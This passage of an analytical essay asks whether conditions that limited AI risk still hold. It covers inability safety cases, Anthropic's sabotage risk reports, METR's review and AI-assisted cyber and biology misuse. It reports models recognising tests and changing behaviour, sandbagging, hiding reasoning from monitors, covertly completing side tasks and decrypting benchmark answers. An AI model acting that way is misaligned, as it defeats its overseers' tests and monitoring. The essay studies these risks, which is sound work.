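Here p₀ is the chance of harm while the condition holds, which an analyst can estimate from past records, p₁ is the chance of harm once the condition has failed, and q is the chance that it has failed. Suppose p₀ is 0.1% a year and the analyst thinks p₁ would be 5%. If q is 2%, the overall risk is about 0.2%, or twice p₀. If q is 20%, the risk is about 1.1%, or eleven times p₀. People who cite only the record are in effect assuming that q is 0, and people who say only that AI is different are assuming that it is close to 1. Evidence about the driver can narrow the dispute over q. p₁ is harder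 to estimate because the old record contains no cases from after the change.

### Older arguments for AI risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an existential catastrophe was a likely outcome if a very capable AI had the wrong goals. Much of this well-known argument for AI risk depended on a sudden jump, after which one project's system would be far more capable than any other. That system could take control because no rival could stop it, and its developers would have had no chance to learn from smaller failures or to catch weaker systems trying to deceive them.

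The argument does well on one part of the test because it could turn out to be wrong. It depends on AI improving AI so quickly that no other developer can keep up, so steady progress by several developers at similar levels would count against it. Shah and colleagues judged in 2025 that progress did not appear to come in jumps, although they thought automated research could make gradual steps come very quickly.

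Later arguments did not assume a jump in capability. The researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that AI systems with the wrong goals could spread through the economy gradually, until human values had little influence over what happened. This version depends instead on developers failing to correct bad goals, even though they have time to notice them in weaker systems. They might fail because of competition, or because a flawed system can still be useful enough to sell. The argument would be much weaker if developers regularly found such flaws and fixed the causes before release. Other writers turned to misuse, war between great powers and entrenched dictatorship, none of which requires AI to have goals of its own.

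Proponents of an argument can reasonably replace a premise that has failed, but they should usually change the conclusion too. The dangers in newer arguments are often less than existential, and in the late 2010s those arguments' proponents had described them in much less detail than Bostrom had described his. Anyone who stopped assuming a sudden jump in capability but kept the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe needed to show that the new premises supported that estimate equally well.

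*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes one of the most alarming recent arguments, and Barrett and colleagues used it as a hard test of their method. They found that an argument this uncertain may be connected to fact through theory about how future systems would behave, because nobody can measure a system that doesn't exist yet. An analyst can still identify and test the parts of the theory that apply to present models, such as the claim that training does not reliably produce the goals developers intend.

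## Does "the model is not capable enough" still support safety?

Nearly all the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart listed belong to the inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it is not capable enough to cause the harm. The argument is attractive because developers can make it without a theory about the model's goals or faith in safeguards. But it fails once a model becomes capable enough to cause the harm, and AI developers spend much of their effort on making models more capable.

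### How the argument works

*Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, written by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out the steps for arguing that an AI system is not capable enough to cause a given harm. An analyst divides the harm into risk models, each with a kind of attacker, a means of attack and a target, and then identifies the capabilities the system would need for each one. Evaluators can't try out a real attack, so they test the system on stand-in tasks, which they justify by consulting experts or by having people attempt them first. They then compare the results with a threshold above which the developer would need stronger protections. The distance below the threshold is the margin.

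The analyst can save work by concentrating on the easiest harmful tasks, since a system that fails those will very likely fail harder ones too. This assumes that the tasks that are easy for experts are also easy for models, but models' abilities are uneven. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 described Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable at many tasks that take a specialist hours. The same model sometimes got dates wrong and deleted files by accident.

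The rest of the argument comes down to an inequality:

s + e + g < L

For this argument to hold, the model's score on the stand-in tasks (s) has to fall below the threshold (L) by more than the ability that the test failed to draw out (e) plus whatever better tools will add after the test (g), so L − s > e + g. Even then, the inequality covers only the routes to harm that the evaluators thought of.

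Evaluators usually know s and L but have to guess the other two. One of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 shows how large g can be. The model had to speed up programs that run on AI chips, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of expert work. With a new scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up. That was more than double its result with the standard set-up, so the standard result was below 214. An evaluator who ran only the standard set-up would have reported a margin of more than 86, but the new scaffold added over 213.

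The AI Security Institute accepts that its template works best for systems well below the threshold. As results approach the threshold, small errors in e, g or L start to matter, and confidence in the argument should fall. The template doesn't specify where the thresholds should be.

### From "cannot" to "would not"

In 2024, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, divided the risk from scheming into three factors:

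P(catastrophe) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(catastrophe, if it schemes)

An inability argument can address the first or last factor in this product. A developer might show that the model can't scheme, or that it couldn't do serious damage even if nobody tried to stop it. Safeguards also reduce the last factor. The middle factor is about alignment, or whether the model has the goals its developers intended. Balesni and colleagues thought the science behind alignment arguments was "too nascent" for a safety case to rest mainly on them.

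Suppose, with invented figures, that the factors are 1%, 10% and 10%, which gives a risk of 1 in 10,000. If a later model certainly can scheme, the risk rises to 1 in 100. To return to 1 in 10,000, the developer has to reduce both other factors to 1%, or find an equivalent combination. The developer then needs much better evidence about alignment and safeguards to make the same claim as before.

Anthropic's reports show this happening within about six months. They concern what the company calls sabotage, in which a model with access to an organisation's systems uses that access, on its own initiative, in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might distort the results of safety research.

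Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they began writing. They were "moderately confident" that it had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They didn't think these two points were enough by themselves, so they also examined the most plausible routes to harm one by one.

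The February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 makes four main claims. Two are about the model's goals: that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, and that a broad assessment found no sign of any. The other two are about its capabilities: that it is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, and that it is not good enough at secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while safeguards are in place.

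By then the evidence for "cannot" was already weakening. Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy that they could no longer show it was below the threshold, so the company relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants thought that three months of better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. They said it was poor at managing week-long tasks and at finding simple solutions, but they also estimated that it raised productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic concluded that a "clean rule-out is difficult" and expected near-future models to cross the threshold.

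A survey of 16 people is weak evidence even about staff opinion. If 17% of the staff had believed the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The result with the new scaffold suggests that the people who knew the model best might also have been wrong about how much new tools would help it.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that the company had released only to selected customers. It assesses separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would get past monitoring and security. Tests of covert abilities inform both assessments, but inability is no longer a main claim of its own. The model had the opportunity to take most of the actions that worried Anthropic, and the company could not rule out any route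 to harm based on limits to the model's access alone.

| Model and date of report | Stated risk | What Anthropic reported about ability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, October 2025 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Moderate confidence that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Very low but not negligible | Most automated autonomy tests saturated; margin to the threshold unclear |
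| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Much more capable, and in use with more autonomy |

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far and said its monitoring had improved, yet it put the overall risk higher than before. Better behaviour did not fully make up for greater ability. The company also gave less weight to the good record of earlier models, because the jump in capability was larger than in previous releases. Its experiments in deliberately training models to behave badly had suggested that small changes to training don't readily produce subtle saboteurs, but those models were much weaker. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it thought tolerable for this model but not for much more capable ones.

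Other organisations have made the same shift. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, led the 2024 paper. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (October 2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make: that training did not reward the model for subverting them, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect any reasoning about it. None of these is a claim that the model is unable to scheme. In the 2024 paper, inability came first and alignment was supporting evidence.

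These arguments still depend on limits to what the model can do, but those limits now support the evidence that it is safe instead of directly ruling out harm. A developer who argues that a model would not do something usually relies on tests of its behaviour, and those tests are much weaker evidence if the model can recognise them as tests. Anthropic acknowledged in February that limits on the model's capabilities more often play an indirect role, by giving the company confidence that a simple check would catch bad behaviour. The claim that a model would not cause harm therefore still depends on its being unable to fool its developer, and that condition may also fail as models improve.

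### What the outside reviewers disputed

METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report with access to the unredacted text and to Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and it agreed with three of the four main claims. It recorded "Uncertain" for the other, that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from the assessment.

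METR had two main objections. The first was that Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them and how that changed its behaviour. METR also knew of some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which made further undetected misbehaviour more plausible. The second objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. METR did not think a small staff survey would reliably catch a worrying new ability, and wanted more falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model would manage.

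The reviewers also examined a test in which evaluators ask the model to complete a suspicious side task without a monitor noticing. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time, more than recent models. Anthropic took this as a sign that a model with a real hidden goal would almost certainly get caught. That is reasonable for a harm that takes many separate actions, because if attempts were independent, five in a row would all succeed only about once in 5,000 tries. An 18% success rate offers much less protection against a harm that takes only one or two actions. METR expected that further training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. As a result, METR worried slightly less about this ability and slightly more that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

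METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That track record is sensible evidence, but a developer can't have it when deciding whether to release a model. It is also weak evidence about a model that waits for a better opportunity.

Measuring ability has become harder for outsiders too. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, the measurement depended heavily on how METR chose to detect and treat certain results. METR also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams before it could publish its post about the test.

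### Do models behave in tests as they do in use?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways it can spoil a test. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities (sandbagging), or act more cooperatively than it would in real use.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would behave badly in real use. A good model always passes the test. A bad one passes 10% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and always passes if it does. If bad models never recognise the test, a pass lowers the analyst's estimate from 10% to about 1%. If they recognise it half the time, the estimate falls only to about 6%, and if they always recognise it, the estimate stays at 10%. In that last case, more tests of the same kind don't help. In the formula used for clay and harbours, the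 value b of each passed test shrinks towards zero as bad models recognise the test more often, but it doesn't become negative.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditing that deliberately looks for misbehaviour. It also discusses where each falls short. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. Such a model may give the answers evaluators expect.

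The most recent figures on evaluation awareness in Anthropic's models come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published with the model in November. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity went through transcripts of automated behavioural tests, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how far the choices changed, or in which direction. A model that behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test could score high on recognition and still give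 trustworthy results.

An outside experiment from the same week did look at behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and used one environment, with the wording that had looked most telling in earlier tests, so the average effect may well be smaller.

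In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to the usual worry that models behave better when tested. The test results alone would have made the models look less safe than they were.

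Hsu and Arnesen then tried to find out why. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results when the stated purpose was correct and lowered them when it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. This may help explain peralice's result, because the added line both announced a test and described it as a test of behaviour.

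An experiment suggests, however, that ordinary tests made Opus 4.6 look somewhat better than it was. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a passage from the system card reporting that misaligned behaviour increased moderately when Anthropic damped a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with being tested. The rate rose above the ordinary rate for Opus 4.5 but stayed below the ordinary rate for Sonnet 4.5. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so the increase probably didn't come just from disturbing the model.

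Together, these results are strong evidence that models can behave differently in tests, but weak evidence about which way a given test is wrong. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models seem to become more aware of their situation as they become more capable. If so, whether models behave the same way in tests and in use depends on general capability, and no single developer can ensure that they do by training its models differently. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that a research lab had found that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

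A model that recognises a test can also distort measurements of its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers. This inflates the score, which is the safer kind of error for an inability argument because the model seems closer to dangerous capability than it is. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, has the opposite effect. Anthropic thinks Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have sandbagged on mathematics and programming, because training had pushed it to do well on similar tasks. It finds sandbagging harder to rule out in tests of sabotage skills, which training had not covered.

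Developers can also make tests harder to tell apart from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI replayed past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. During the replays, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they do in ordinary traffic. According to the study's summary on LessWrong, when the real rate of some misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the replays had predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a method based on difficult prompts.

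Replays work less well when a model acts through tools, because evaluators have to imitate files, networks and earlier results convincingly. OpenAI also says replays represent only behaviour common enough to show up in current traffic. One rare action, in a situation that no past conversation contains, might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Replays are therefore good evidence about everyday misbehaviour but much weaker evidence about the harms in Anthropic's risk reports.

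Outsiders are starting to check the quality of the tests. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a plan for its staff to spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

### How much does written reasoning reveal?

Developers can read the reasoning that models write out before answering, or have another model monitor it. This gives them evidence that doesn't depend on a model behaving normally in tests. But it works only while the model does its difficult thinking in text that people can understand.

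Anthropic claims only that Opus 4.6 can't do much step-by-step thinking outside the text. It has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning, since studies have found that models leave out unflattering facts. A language model writes one token at a time, and the computation behind each token runs through a fixed number of stages. A long chain of reasoning needs more steps than that, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This limit comes from the way today's models are built.

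Anthropic tested the claim by replacing the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. If the exact wording had carried a hidden code, the paraphrase should have destroyed it and lowered the scores, but the scores didn't fall. Mathematics is a fair test because Anthropic trained the model heavily on it and hidden reasoning would have been useful there, but it is only one kind of task.

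In another test, Opus 4.6 did slightly better on some problems when evaluators gave it meaningless filler, such as a row of numbers, in place of its own reasoning. The model was evidently using the extra tokens to compute something that did not appear in the text. According to Anthropic, this hidden computation can run in parallel but can hardly build one step on another, so it is much weaker than written reasoning.

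A model may not need a long chain of reasoning to suspect that it is being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate a model's internal activity into plain sentences, and used it on Opus 4.6 before release. They found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and confirmed them with independent methods. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on LessWrong, reports that researchers later found Mythos adjusting its behaviour in tests without any trace of this in its written reasoning.

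These findings are compatible with Anthropic's modest claim. A quick judgement such as "this looks like a test" can fit within the computation behind a few tokens, while a plan with many steps probably can't. Readable reasoning is therefore better evidence against elaborate schemes than against simple ones. It provides the least evidence about whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which is the problem that most weakens behavioural tests, so the two kinds of evidence make up for each other's weaknesses less than one might hope.

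The condition could fail in several ways. Developers might adopt designs that let models reason at length in a form nobody can read, or models might get better at working without text. Training that rewards reasoning for looking harmless could also teach a model to leave the harmful parts out. Anthropic says it did not directly reward Opus 4.6 for making its reasoning look a particular way. However, some of its early training used transcripts from earlier models, and those models' distant predecessors had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. It would be useful to test each new model on hard problems with written reasoning switched off, because a large rise in scores would show the condition weakening before anyone caught a model hiding a plan.

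### Where inability still holds

Inability arguments are still in use, and their critics can overstate how much has changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covered all the company's models in February, still relied on inability for two of its four categories of catastrophic risk. The company judged that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research in key fields and could not yet help well-resourced groups create new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. For known weapons, it relied on safeguards around Opus 4.6 but gave lighter protection to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model with noticeably weaker abilities. A company can therefore reasonably use different arguments for different models at the same time.

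Anthropic made these judgements before it released Mythos Preview. It called the risk from automated research very low, but was less sure about the risk from new weapons, which it described as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

Some inability claims will also stay useful after a model crosses a threshold. As the AI Security Institute points out, a developer that relies on safeguards against misuse by people still has to argue that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm on purpose. The developer would need a different argument for a model that could defeat its own safeguards.

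Developers can also measure the margin between a model's score and the threshold instead of asking colleagues for an impression. Suppose a test has a threshold of 60 points and a new model scores 20, leaving a margin of 40. The developer repeats the test with different teams and tools and finds that the best set-up adds 10 points to the usual one. It also finds that tools invented after release never added more than 12 points to its last few models. Together, these gains suggest that the original score might be 22 points too low, which is well within the margin. If the next model scores 45, the margin is only 15, and the developer should stop relying on the model's inability as evidence of safety, even though the model is still below the threshold. However, the 12 points come from older models, and a more capable model may gain more from the same tools.

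The argument that a model is not capable enough works only if the test is hard enough that the model scores well below the maximum. A developer whose tests have become too easy could set longer tasks and publish predictions of the kind METR asked for, such as that the model will fail at least eight of ten specified week-long projects even with the best tools available. If the model completes five of them, everyone will know that the argument has failed.

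## Does the scarcity of skilled people still limit misuse?

A model capable of helping with a serious attack may still do little damage if very few of its users are both able and willing to carry one out. Most people who want to cause mass harm don't know how to break into a bank's computers or grow a dangerous microbe, and those who do know how mostly have no wish to do harm. This argument holds only if serious harm takes skills that few people have. Those skills are rare because they take years of training, which AI might shorten or make unnecessary.

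### Four factors

A simple product shows what the argument depends on:

H = N · w · a · s

H is the expected number of successful attacks a year, N is the number of people able to attempt one, w is the share of those people who are willing to, a is the number of attempts each willing person makes a year, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | N | w | a | s | H |
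|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 5% | 1 |
| AI makes ten times as many people able | 100,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 5% | 10 |
| Defenders then cut the success rate to a tenth | 100,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.5% | 1 |
| AI also lets each attacker make 20 times as many attempts | 100,000 | 0.1% | 40 | 0.5% | 20 |

At the start, ten willing people make a total of 20 attempts, and one succeeds. When N rises tenfold, so does H, even though nobody has become more malicious. Better defence can cancel the whole increase only if it improves by the same factor as N, and it has to improve again if attempts become cheaper.

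The second row assumes that the people AI adds are as willing and able to carry out an attack as the existing experts, which is doubtful. Long training may screen out unstable people, and it gives those who finish it a career to lose, so newcomers could be more willing to do harm than experts are. But the most determined attackers may already have learned the skill, which would make newcomers less willing. If the 90,000 newcomers are a fifth as willing as the experts and succeed half as often when they try, they add 0.9 successful attacks a year, and H rises to 1.9 instead of 10.

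### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Hackers usually get into a computer through a vulnerability, a mistake in its software or settings. They have to find the mistake and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that many software flaws go unnoticed for years because only a few experts have had the skill to find and exploit them.

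Anthropic published this on 7 April 2026, when it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to large companies such as Apple and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, along with up to $100 million of free use. In June it added about 150 more organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

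In the formula, the restriction was meant to keep N down while defenders lowered s. It could work only until other developers had similar models, and that may not have taken long. Five weeks later, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good at finding bugs and writing exploits.

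Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capabilities since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The standard GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. These estimates combine about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Some people had seen no gap between the two models because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

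The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview did much worse on curl, finding one minor flaw and raising four false alarms, but curl is heavily audited and other AI tools had reportedly scanned it already.

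Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) calls it "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. That objection does not address the evidence on exploits, and it gives little reason to worry less about misuse. If older and cheaper models could already find these flaws, expertise was becoming less of a barrier before April, and restricting one model protected less than Anthropic hoped.

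Some people who work in security were less worried. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called the model a real advance but said the wider reaction "is not substantiated by what we actually know" about its use in the field (Insurance Journal, *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026). Early users told Axios that skilled people still had to direct such models and check their work. So in May, attackers still seemed to need some expertise to get much out of a powerful model.

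The scarcity of skilled people seems to limit misuse less than it did. The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks for models to attack. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one that represented a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median cost of a successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

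AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC also considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. It expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027. Anyone can download and run these models, and their developers cannot restrict access once the files are public.

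### More attacks, but familiar ones

In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining software designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These systems worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. However, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and were easy to detect, and standard good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

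This looks more like a rise in a, the number of attempts per attacker, than in N. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. Attack counts don't show how many attackers are newcomers, so it is still unclear how many unskilled people AI has turned into capable hackers.

The scarcity of skilled attackers also used to limit harm because each one had time for only so many targets. A small firm with a forgotten password on an old server might have been safe for years because nobody competent had looked. The NCSC now says that attackers can find such mistakes in minutes. Of the protections that scarcity provided, the limit on attackers' time has weakened most visibly.

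Attacks have increased, but at the start of November experts had not yet seen exploitation of flaws rise in step with the surge in discoveries, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

### Defenders are short of people too

Finding a flaw doesn't make anyone safer until people fix it. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, then write, test and release a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that software security used to be limited by how fast people could find flaws and is now limited by how fast they can verify, report and patch them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

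Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Openwall (2026) recorded the figures for May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, yet the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. That backlog may be overstated, because 3,225 of the November reports went to maintainers without an outside check and may include false alarms, and because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it. But even more candidate flaws were still awaiting review. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the models' 37,966 candidates, and confirmed 94% of those they reviewed.

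Organisations that control their own code have done better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version of Firefox. Companies using the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

A patch protects only those who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital installs each patch after 14 days and that attackers need 30 days to turn a newly published patch into an exploit. The hospital has 16 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 13 days after every patch, even though its staff work as fast as before. It will also have more patches to install. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that the NCSC told organisations to prepare for this increase. The NCSC now wants patches installed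 within hours on systems connected to the internet.

The shortage of security experts, which has held back both attackers and defenders, may therefore be starting to help mainly attackers. This would happen if attackers came to need fewer experts while defenders still needed as many as before. It is uncertain whether this has happened overall, and it may not last, since AI can also help to write and test patches. Martin reports that David Chismon of the NCSC expects attackers to gain more in the short term because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

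### Can people learn laboratory skills from a model?

The argument from scarcity has additional support in biology, because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge. These are skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy or handling them without contaminating them. If people can learn such skills only by practising alongside someone experienced, a model trained on every textbook can't teach them, and N stays small.

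Until recently the evidence came mostly from written tests and from laboratory pilots with ten people or fewer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that simulated the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks.

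The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, the study's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it, so they overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them.

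With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. In the later tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

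### Which part of the work was hard?

The details of the trial give mixed support to the claim about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading. But more than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells with no teacher, though experts had expected this task to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor. Online video seems to have already removed much of the barrier to learning this skill.

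One of the tasks novices struggled with most was partly intellectual, since they had to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right materials. The models often gave them wrong answers. Such mistakes have little to do with tacit knowledge, and better models would probably make fewer of them.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to several leading models did better than novices without them on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. Novices' inability to tell a good answer from a bad one may therefore limit what they can do with models for now, but it would matter less if models needed less checking.

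Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst that leading AI could do. Their participants used models from mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial, and nobody had tools that automate laboratory work. Participants could not study outside their four-hour sessions, whereas a real attacker could spend months on the problem. The trial was also easier than reality in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. To do the whole job alone, a novice would need AI to help with all of that too.

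There seems to be no later published trial of novices in a physical laboratory, so the best evidence on hands-on work is more than 15 months old. It is still a good reason to doubt that 2025 models turned beginners into capable biologists, but it is much weaker evidence about models from late 2026.

### A quiet record means less in biology

The scarcity of skilled hackers visibly protects people less than it used to. Hackers attack constantly, so a change in their methods shows up within months. Biological attacks are so rare that the same protection might be weakening in biology without anyone noticing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world should expect 0.01 successful biological attacks a year and that AI raises this to 0.1. The chance of a year with no attack falls only from 99% to about 90%, so several such years in a row would be unsurprising even after a tenfold rise in risk.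 A single successful attack might kill far more people than thousands of computer break-ins.

In biology, researchers therefore have to rely on trials, which are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, by which time Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. A shorter trial could repeat one or two of the same tasks with each new generation of models. If novices with AI began to succeed at the sequence-analysis task much more often than novices without it, one of the barriers in the 2025 trial would no longer be holding them back. The cell-growing task would show separately whether models were getting better at teaching manual skills.

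## Are citizens still protected if the state needs fewer people?

A shortage of willing helpers limits governments as well as criminals. A government that wants to spy on its citizens or break up their protests needs many people to do it, and some of them may refuse. It also needs the public to work, because taxes on wages and spending pay for much of what it does. Constitutions and elections also protect citizens, but officials have more reason to respect these protections while the government depends on the public.

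The condition is that rulers need the cooperation of a large number of people. Its driver is that machines can't do those people's jobs.

### The cost of following someone

Secret surveillance used to take many people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full time in a country of around 16 million, and also relied on well over 100,000 informers.

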